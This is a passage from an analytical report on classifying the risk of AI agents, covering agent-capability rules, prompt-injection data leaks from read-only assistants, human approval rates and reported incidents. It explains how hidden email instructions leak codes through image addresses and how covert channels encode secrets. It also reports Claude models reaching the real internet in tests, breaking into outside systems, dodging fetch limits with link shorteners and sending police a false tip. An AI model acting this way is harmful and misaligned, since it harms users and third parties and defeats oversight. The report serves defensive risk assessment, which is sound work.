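If changing state and communicating externally are separate properties, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations instead of eight. An agent with A and B can then also change state, communicate externally, or do both. Meta's rule requires supervision in all three cases, but Willison's trifecta covers only the two with external communication. Meta's broader property is better for identifying risky agents because it also covers, for example, an agent that reads suppliers' emails and updates payment records but cannot send anything. A hostile email could make it replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the company could lose a lot of money without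 the data theft that Willison describes.

Property C is less useful for choosing controls, because an engineer who knows only that an agent has it can't tell which controls the agent needs. A backup can restore an altered record but cannot bring back leaked data, and blocking the agent's network access stops leaks but doesn't protect payment records from being altered.

An email summariser that can search and open messages but cannot send, edit or delete them shows the difference. It writes a summary, and the user's mail program displays it, loading any images from the web. Suppose a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to find the latest password-reset code and end the summary with an image from the stranger's website, with the code in the image's address. When the user opens the summary, the mail program requests that address, and the stranger reads the code in the website's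 log. The user doesn't have to click on anything else, and the mailbox is unchanged.

| Classification | Result for the summariser |
|---|---|
| AWS | Scope 1, if its steps are fixed, because it cannot change anything |
| MCP hints | The mail tools are read-only, so a client may skip confirmation. Loading the image is not a tool call, so it has no label. |
| Willison | All three parts of the trifecta |
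| Meta | A, B and C, so it needs supervision |

(Strictly, the request adds a line to a log on the stranger's server, which is a lasting change outside the agent. Hardly anyone who was checking write permissions would count it.)

An assessor using Meta's rule will classify this design correctly only if they remember that property C includes communicating externally. An assessor who read C as "can change things" would record only A and B and approve the design. The assessor also has to look beyond the tool list, because the outbound channel is in the program that displays the answer. The simplest fix is to stop that program from loading remote images, which removes C. Meta recommends a similar precaution for the travel assistant, allowing web requests only to addresses that trusted sources return, not to those the agent constructs. According to Willison, vendors have had to close channels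 like this in many commercial assistants.

### Excessive agency and least agency

OWASP, the software-security organisation, starts from what an agent's task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. It has three possible causes:

- Excessive functionality: a tool chosen for reading documents can also modify and delete them.
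- Excessive permissions: a tool reads one user's files through an account that can open everyone's.
- Excessive autonomy: a tool deletes documents without asking the user to confirm.

OWASP thus treats autonomy as a part of agency, whereas AWS defines them separately.

OWASP's example is also an email summariser, but its mail tool can send messages. A hostile email makes the agent search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. To prevent this, OWASP suggests a tool that can only read mail, a login with read-only rights, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. Limiting how fast the agent can send would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack.

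These are sound fixes for that summariser, but they don't protect the one that loads images. It already has a read-only tool and a read-only login, and it has no messages for the user to send. OWASP also advises against giving an agent a tool for fetching web addresses unless it needs one. That advice is more relevant, but it doesn't help here because the mail program fetches the images.

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list of the main risks for LLM applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For this edition, OWASP (2026) compared experts' opinions with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sponsors security work on agents, thinks the opinions and the incident data match most clearly on excessive agency. This supports giving the risk priority, but the ranking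 doesn't measure how many incidents a narrower set of tools would have prevented.

OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025 because its earlier work on excessive agency did not go deep enough, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The new list introduced the principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The identity-software company Auth0 presents the principle as a step beyond least privilege because it also considers autonomy.

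If a calendar assistant's job is to book meetings, least privilege allows it to write to the calendar. Least agency also requires a reason for letting it choose a time and book without asking the user. If a fixed workflow could do the job, or the user could easily confirm each booking, the assistant has more freedom than it needs.

Neither principle rules out the lethal trifecta. Suppose a company wants an agent to answer strangers' emails using customers' private files. The agent needs to read the emails, open the files and send replies, so a test of necessity would allow each permission, even though the combination is dangerous. A rule about combinations is therefore useful alongside least privilege, and Meta presents its rule as a supplement to that principle.

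### Safe tools in an unsafe sequence

One objection to any method that starts with individual tools is that harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence. OWASP's list of ten risks for agents includes, in Microsoft's summary, the misuse of legitimate tools through "unsafe chaining". For example, one tool might copy files into a folder and another might share a folder with a customer. Each has ordinary uses, but if the agent copies the salary list into the shared folder, the customer can read it.

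Combination rules answer part of this objection by ignoring the order of calls and treating any possible dangerous sequence as one that will happen. This is a strong answer for data theft by prompt injection, because no ordering of the tools can complete the theft if one of the three capabilities is truly absent.

Classifying each tool separately also takes far less work than classifying every combination. An agent with 20 tools could have any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets of them in a session, too many for anyone to review. An assessor can instead decide whether each tool has each of Meta's three properties, which takes 20 × 3 = 60 judgements. Software can then combine the properties of whichever tools are present.

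This shortcut can miss properties that a set of tools has but no single tool in it does. Suppose only employees can edit a company's wiki, so the assessor treats it as a trusted source. If an agent gets a tool that saves web pages to the wiki, strangers' text can reach everyone who reads it. A web research agent with A and C may save a hostile page there, and a coding agent with B and C may later read it. Each session obeys the Rule of Two, but together they give an attacker a route to live systems.

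An agent's own memory can also carry untrusted text from one session to another. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a memory-poisoning attack on Gemini. A new session therefore starts free of earlier untrusted text only if it does not load memories from a session that read such text. Labels on stored data could help, because the wiki page would still be marked as coming from the web.

A general-purpose tool may have all three properties by itself. A shell, for example, can run any command on a computer, so it can read files, change them and contact other machines. OWASP recommends replacing such tools with narrower ones where possible, such as a tool that only writes a particular file. Coding agents often cannot work with only narrow tools, so it is more useful to classify their shell together with its sandbox, which can limit what the shell does by blocking network access and keeping out private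 files.

Some harmful sequences can occur without an attacker. An agent with B and C could send the salary list to the customer because the model chose the wrong folder, and the combination rules allow this. They also don't stop an agent from deleting an old backup just before a repair goes wrong. Preventing such errors requires conditions on the actions themselves, such as letting the delete tool run only if a newer backup exists.

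The rules are also hardest to follow for the assistants people most want. An agent that handles someone's inbox has to read strangers' mail, use private context and send replies, so it falls in the one row of Meta's table that requires supervision. Meta expects supervision to be particularly difficult for agents that run in the background, where human approval is "disruptive or ineffective", and is researching whether other AI agents could supervise them instead.

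## Can a system that only reads cause harm?

A single compromised request can cause harm even if the system cannot change records, although Medgyessy rates the risk of AWS's lowest scope as "minimal". Private data may leak through an outbound channel, a read request may trigger a side effect, permitted facts may together reveal a forbidden one, or someone may act on a bad answer.

### Data that leaves with the answer

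The email summariser that leaked a password-reset code was hypothetical, but Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email and files, had a real weakness of the same kind. The company Aim Security found it and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the case, using Aim's name for it. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, but it could not send email by itself. An outsider could send the employee an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot might retrieve later while answering an ordinary question. Its answer could then leak private information, because the employee's own software contacted an outside server to display the answer. Researchers call this a zero-click flaw because the employee only had to use Copilot as usual.

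Microsoft had three defences. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy limited which sites the display could load content from. The researchers got past all three. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, so customers had nothing to install. It reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

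*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the scale that security teams use for ordinary software. CVSS gives a total loss of confidentiality (leaking everything) the same weight as a total loss of integrity (unauthorised alteration of everything).

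Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection used to extract data from an AI system in production. Whether it was the first depends on whether one counts attacks that require the victim to act. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, which could put data from a user's inbox into a link, but the data leaked only if the user clicked it. Amazon's assistant, Amazon Q for Business, had the same kind of leak, which Amazon fixed by no longer displaying links.

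SearchLeak was a 2026 flaw in Enterprise Search, the part of Copilot that searches an organisation's content. It could expose emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes (Taler, 2026). The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft website, and that link carried the outsider's instruction. Removing strangers' emails from the search would therefore not have been enough to prevent the leak.

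| | EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant could read | The employee's email and files | The employee's email, calendar and indexed files |
| What the victim had to do | Use Copilot as usual | Click one link |
| CVSS score from Microsoft | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| CVSS score from the national database | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Fix on Microsoft's servers | May 2025 | Early June 2026 |

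Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* explains that the SearchLeak scores differ because Microsoft treated the click as a mitigating factor, while the national database assessed the flaw as needing no user action. The Next Web reported that Microsoft still rated the flaw critical under its own severity system. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* confirms that administrators didn't need to do anything for the fix.

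*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click leaks in Copilot on 3 December 2026. Microsoft had fixed the last of them on 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Saving files and running code go beyond reading, so only the image route is clear evidence about read-only systems. A documented block on outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox also failed.

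Other companies' products have had similar flaws. In June 2025, researchers reported ShadowLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected inbox and send out what it found. OpenAI's servers made the outgoing request, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might not have noticed the leak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma Security found a zero-click leak in Google's corporate assistant the same month, and that Google has since patched it.

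A defender of AWS's line can correctly reply that the fault in all these cases was the outbound channel, not the reading. Closing that channel therefore protects the data, but withholding write permission does not. For example, removing Copilot's permission to edit documents would not have stopped EchoLeak.

The better reply is that researchers found these flaws first and vendors fixed them, apparently before anyone lost data. The cases therefore show that such leaks are possible and severe, but not that they are common. Still, the lack of known victims is less reassuring for leaks than it would be for altered records, because copying a file leaves no change in it for anyone to find.

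### Requests that do more than fetch

IPFYI's *RFC 9110 Internet Standard* explains that RFC 9110, a web standard published in June 2022, defines what each type of web request means separately from how computers transmit it. The standard calls a request method "safe" if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. The most common safe method is GET, which browsers use to load pages and images.

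A safe request can still have side effects. Most servers add a line to a log for each request, and a log that fills the disk can bring the server down. Following an advertisement may charge the advertiser's account. Under the standard, such requests still count as safe because the client did not ask for these effects and can't be held accountable for them. The standard also requires site owners to disable any link that would, for example, delete a page when software merely retrieves it. Search engines and other programs follow links automatically and would otherwise delete pages by accident.

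In the standard, "safe" describes what the client asked for, not what happens as a result. This works well when the client and server cooperate, but it gives little protection against a hostile server, whose owner may want the side effect. In an EchoLeak-type leak, the image request is safe by this definition, yet the attacker receives the data through the server's log.

A read-only assistant can cause harm by accident, without an attacker. Suppose it follows the links in an employee's email to gather background for a summary. If the linked sites act as soon as someone opens a link, the assistant could accept a meeting invitation, approve an expense claim or use up a single-use login link. Restricting the assistant's account on those sites may not help, because such links often contain a secret code that authorises the action by itself.

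The reply is that these sites are badly built, because under the standard they should require a different kind of request for such actions. An organisation can enforce this on its own systems and can also give the assistant a database account without write permission. Neither measure covers the open web, where the safest course is to let the assistant open only addresses that someone has checked.

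*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a program that someone else wrote and gives it confidential data. The problem is to confine the program so that it can't pass the data to anyone but the customer. Lampson notes that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

Lampson lists several ways a confined program can leak data, one of which requires only permission to read files. Suppose a computer does not let anyone write to a file while another program has it open. The confined program can hold a file open to signal a 1 or leave it closed to signal a 0, and an accomplice can receive the signal by trying to write to the file. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so it fits into 20 of these signals (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). At ten signals a second, the confined program can leak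 the code in two seconds without changing any files.

Lampson sorts the leaks into three categories, and each has a counterpart in a modern assistant:

| Category | Example from 1973 | Counterpart in a read-only assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the program's owner can open later | Saved memory that another user's session loads |
| Legitimate channels | The bill for running the program | The displayed answer, with its links and images |
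| Covert channels | The program's effect on the computer's speed | The order in which the assistant opens permitted pages |

A list of approved websites does not fully prevent an assistant that only reads from leaking data. Suppose the assistant may open any of 1,000 pages on an approved site, and an attacker can see the site's log. There are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 possible sequences of two visits, enough to represent every six-digit code. The assistant could therefore reveal a code to the attacker through two visits that each look like ordinary reading.

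Lampson rejects total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, as impractical. The alternative is "masking", under which the customer decides everything the program puts into a channel. For an assistant, this means the user or fixed software, not the model, chooses each web address. Where masking is too burdensome, Lampson suggests limiting how much information a channel can carry. In a 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels reduces performance unreasonably.

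Few offices need to go that far. A stranger who sends an email can't normally watch which files are open on the recipient's company server, so most covert channels have no one to receive the data. They matter more when an attacker shares a computer with the agent or already has a program inside the network. For an ordinary assistant, the displayed answer, web requests and saved memory deserve attention first, though a list of the agent's write permissions may include none of them.

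### Facts that add up

Some disclosures need neither an attacker nor an outbound channel. Suppose a company lets its managers ask a read-only assistant for the average salary of any team. To protect individuals, the assistant answers only if the team has at least five members. Priya joins a team of six on 1 April, and nobody else's pay changes.

| Date | People in the team | Average salary | Total (people × average) |
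|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 6 | £52,000 | £312,000 |
| 1 April | 7 | £54,000 | £378,000 |

Priya earns £378,000 − £312,000 = £66,000. Both answers satisfied the rule about team size, and the date Priya joined isn't secret. But combined, they reveal a salary the company meant to protect.

An assistant that plans its own searches might reveal a new employee's salary to a manager who wasn't looking for it. If the manager asks why the payroll rose in April, the assistant might compare April with March, notice the new arrival and report that person's salary as the explanation. The answer would be correct and helpful, and the assistant would have used only permitted data.

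The difficulty grows quickly with the amount of data. A permission system that checks 1,000 records one at a time makes 1,000 decisions, but those records form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations reveal nothing, and nobody can review them all to find the few that reveal something.

A manager with a calculator could also have worked out Priya's salary, so the agent added no access, and the flaw lies in the company's rule. But a lot of information stays private in practice only because people don't bother to put it together. An agent that can run dozens of searches for each question removes this protection. The risk is greater if the agent can read more than the person asking, because its answer may then combine facts that this person could not have looked up.

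The arithmetic is certain, but how often workplace agents do this is unknown. Huang's limits on query volume would not stop it, because the example needs only two queries.

Less precise answers help somewhat. If the assistant rounds each average to the nearest £1,000, the first total could be from £309,000 to £315,000 and the second from £374,500 to £381,500. Priya's salary then lies between £59,500 and £72,500, so a curious colleague still learns quite a lot. The company could instead refuse any question about a group that differs from an earlier one by a single person. It would then have to track questions across all managers, because two of them could combine their answers. Denying the assistant access to salaries is much simpler, provided that its task does not require them.

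### Answers that people act on

A read-only assistant can also cause a change by persuading someone to make it. It might recommend the wrong supplier, because of a hostile document or its own mistake, and an employee might then sign the contract. The more readily people follow a model's advice, the more serious this risk is. Two large studies from 2026 measured AI persuasion and got very different results.

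Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI moved opinions further than every group of people it faced:

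| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median) | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 13 conversations in the tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but it closed only when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages from 294 words to about 55. The shorter messages contained about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

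Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. This is probably the most worrying result for a workplace, because the case for read-only systems relies on users to catch bad answers.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. When the researchers contacted some participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

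These participants had agreed to sit through a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for a further eight weeks:

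- The control group kept the ordinary assistant.
- The stealth group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.
- The last group kept the ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by the single open conversation. On a ballot measure, the estimated shifts would have been 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero. The assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the stealth group never saw it mentioned. Those who saw the argument still moved less than a fifth as far as people in the open conversation.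 The stealth group also rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

Neither study tested workplace advice, and their results apply to it only in part. Stealth persuasion was limited by a shortage of chances to bring up the subject, but that limit is largely absent at work. A buyer who asks an assistant to compare three suppliers has already raised the subject and will probably read the whole answer. Someone who plants false text in a supplier's brochure needs to influence only that one answer. Persuasion fades over several months, but that offers little protection if the buyer signs the contract the same afternoon.

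Other differences make workplace advice safer. A buyer can check a price or a delivery date against a record, but not a view on basic income. Employees may also know the subject well, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments the AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). The stakes in the experiments were also low, since the most anyone could give away was a £1 bonus.

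More importantly, the researchers instructed the models to persuade. They did not test whether hidden text in a document could make an assistant argue for the option an outsider wanted, or how often employees would follow such advice. The studies make it plausible that a misleading answer can change a decision without the user noticing, but they can't be used to estimate a rate of bad decisions for a risk assessment.

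The main argument for AWS's line still holds here, because a person can catch a bad recommendation before acting on it. This safeguard works best when the employee checks the underlying record. One who reads only the assistant's summary is relying on the assistant's own account of the evidence to check its conclusion.

A reading agent's answer may go to another agent instead of a person, as the AWS DevOps Agent's repair instructions can. Lampson's rules for confinement cover a similar case. If a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second must be confined too. By the same logic, an assessor should rate a reading agent together with any agent that acts automatically on its output.

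### When "read-only" earns a low rating

A read-only system is still less dangerous than one that can also write, if both have the same data, inputs and channels. If a read-only assistant is given a tool that edits records, it can still leak data, combine it and mislead people as before, but it can now also damage records directly.

The comparison can go the other way when the systems differ. An assistant that switches the office lights is a writer, but its worst mistake leaves people in the dark for a minute. An assistant that can read a whole company's email is only a reader, and one leak from it could be far more costly. A low rating for a read-only system should therefore depend on conditions that its write permissions do not reveal:

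| Condition | What to check | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| No untrusted input | Outsiders can't write any text that reaches the model, including text supplied by a link | Hidden instructions can distort answers or start a leak |
| Narrow data | Every user may see all the data the assistant can read, and anything that follows from combining it | Permitted facts can reveal a protected one |
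| No outbound channel | Neither the assistant nor the program that displays its answers can contact an outside server | Private data can leave |
| Reading without side effects | The systems it reads enforce read-only access, and retrieving something triggers no action | A request can accept, approve or use up something |
| An independent check | Someone consults the original record before acting on an important answer, and no agent acts on it automatically | A false answer can turn into a real change |

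The low rating is right for a system that meets all five conditions, such as an assistant that answers staff questions in plain text from the company's published holiday policy. It can still give a wrong answer, but an employee can check the policy before booking a flight, and the assistant has no secret information to reveal.

Some conditions partly make up for the absence of others. If an assistant reads strangers' text but has narrow access to data and no outbound channel, the main remaining danger is a misleading answer. If it reads only trusted text but can search the public web, outsiders cannot direct it, but it may still disclose something by accident. For example, a search for "redundancy rules Leeds office closure" reveals a good deal to the search company about an announcement that staff have not heard yet.

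The calendar assistant meets the conditions only in some designs, even when it cannot book anything. A fixed workflow that receives free and busy times from two calendars and displays its suggestions as plain text comes close to meeting all of them. A version that opens event descriptions reads text that strangers can write, and may also see the reason for a colleague's hospital appointment.

AWS requires a fixed path in Scope 1, which helps, but a fixed workflow can still read a stranger's email in one step and a confidential file in the next, then display an answer that loads an image. A low risk rating would be wrong for such a workflow, even though it belongs in Scope 1.

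Assistants like Copilot cannot meet the first condition without losing much of their usefulness. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from internal documents in the model's input, filtering its inputs and outputs, and strictly limiting what the display can load. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external communications out of Copilot in certain contexts, though this also excludes some useful information. For the external mail that Copilot still reads, the organisation has to rely mainly on limiting the data Copilot can access and closing the channels that could leak it. Researchers found leaks in Copilot even after the EchoLeak fix, which is a good reason not to rely on closed channels alone.

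## Do approval steps and assigned levels hold in operation?

AWS and Reavis both place an agent lower on their scales if a person must approve its actions. This assumes that the person would stop a bad action. Any assigned level also assumes that the agent stays within the limits it had when someone assessed it. Measurements and incidents from 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions.

### How often people say yes

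Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's March 2026 article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August they accepted 97%, according to *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report by 华尔街见闻 on data from Anthropic.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, almost the same rate as someone who always clicks "yes". In the August data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This gap suggests that users will say no when they can see what is at stake, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't measure attention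 alone.

Many users turn off approval requests as they gain experience. Anthropic tracked this in a February study, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions, as Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, but cautions that some people may just be changing a default they never liked.

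Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9% according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study. These users may be replacing approval with supervision, or moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop" in the NCSC's terms. That can be sensible for work that is easy to undo, but it is a poor choice for a deletion that finishes before anyone can interrupt it.

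### An experiment with a planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of whether reviewers catch bad actions. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the request was changed, so approving it did no damage.

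The researchers gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions in place of a person. This checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations or what the tools return, so neither the agent nor a hostile web page can talk it into a decision. The totals that 华尔街见闻 reports are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

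| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

This result fits poorly with AWS's boundary between Scopes 2 and 3. Turning on auto mode moves an agent from Scope 2 to Scope 3 or higher, yet in this experiment the agent in the higher scope was much safer than the Scope 2 agent.

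Tiredness explains only part of the result. Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so their attention probably declined, but they missed most of the commands even when fresh. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared, since they were being paid to work in a test environment. An engineer whose own company's database is at risk might read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have helped the automatic checker.

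Data from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and a model graded the severity.

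Anthropic had a commercial interest in the findings, although its staff seem to believe them. Willison quotes members of the Claude Code team who say almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. An independent replication would be valuable, preferably with employees who have something at stake.

### What people can still add

In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. Its checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped a user's wishes. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

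In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do so. The user knows that they didn't mean that. This knowledge of intent is the best argument for human approval, and no list of dangerous commands can replace it.

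Approval also records who authorised an action. But if that person clicked without reading, the record makes the action look reviewed when it wasn't. AWS warns that reflexive approval shifts liability to people "placed in a position to fail".

The usual remedy is to ask for approval less often, and only for actions with serious consequences. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Including outgoing connections is useful because it also puts a checkpoint on agents that can only read.

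Auto mode applies a version of this idea. Reading a file never triggers the checker, and neither does an edit inside the project, which the user can easily reverse. Fetching a web page does trigger it, even though that is also only reading. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. This way, the user sees a few suspicious cases instead of hundreds of routine ones.

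No published figure measures how well people perform under such an arrangement. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but the fresh testers' results suggest that rarity alone won't make people notice a dangerous command. The request probably also has to state the consequence plainly, for example "this deletes 4,000 customer records and there is no backup".

### Levels that change after assignment

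On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on three of its subscription plans, unless users had fixed a different setting. A company might have registered Claude Code as a Scope 2 system in June and had a Scope 3 system by the end of August without changing anything itself.

Users were already changing the level themselves. 华尔街见闻 reports that about a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, and that by June almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Of those users, 5% had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed a general-purpose program such as Python, which has much the same effect. A register that lists the agent as needing approval therefore describes the product's original settings, which users may have changed.

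### Tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic's disclosures from July to October 2026 contain larger gaps between the access that people intended and the access that agents had.

| Model | Access intended | Access that existed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A simulated network | The open internet | It entered the systems of a real company that shared a name with the fictional target |
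| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated network | The open internet | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran |
| Internal research model | A simulated network | The open internet | It broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A simulated network | The open internet | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
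| Claude Mythos 5, in a UK government test | The open internet | The open internet | It took a series of unauthorised actions |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Live websites, with some actions forbidden | Live websites, including their forms | It sent the police a false tip |

The first three cases became known after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review that followed, which covered 141,006 test runs. In September Anthropic added the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January.

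All four took place in exercises where a model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had built the exercises and a misconfiguration left the models online. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, because the purpose was to measure what they could do.

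The three July incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. These figures are little evidence of the risk from an office assistant, because nobody has instructed it to attack anything. The incidents also show how long a wrong configuration can go unnoticed. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion.

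Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within six weeks. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had false information about their surroundings. By September, after re-running the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that they had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5's behaviour until they became unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the re-runs.

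These explanations are compatible, since the open connection made the attacks possible and the models' behaviour determined what they did with it. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. When an assessor assigns a level, the connection deserves attention first, because they can test it directly but can only estimate how a model will behave.

### Unintended actions on real websites

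Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less serious behaviour. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that a website restricted to people who paid or had an access token, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

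Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and used a Philadelphia police form to submit a made-up sighting of someone near the scene.

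The police flagged the tip as spam and did not investigate it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

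### Wrong labels, wrong configurations and workarounds

An agent can exceed its assigned level because the label is wrong, because the configuration is wrong, or because the model gets around a restriction. Each fault needs a different check:

| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label: the system works as designed, but the design allows more than the level implies | An assessor classes a web-browsing agent as read-only, though it can submit forms | Compare the level with everything the agent's tools and accounts permit |
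| Wrong configuration: the running system differs from the design | A test without internet access turns out to have it | Attempt the forbidden action before each run |
| Workaround: the restriction exists, but the model finds a way past it | A model uses shortened links to avoid limits on what it may fetch | Have the model try to escape under supervision, and monitor real runs |

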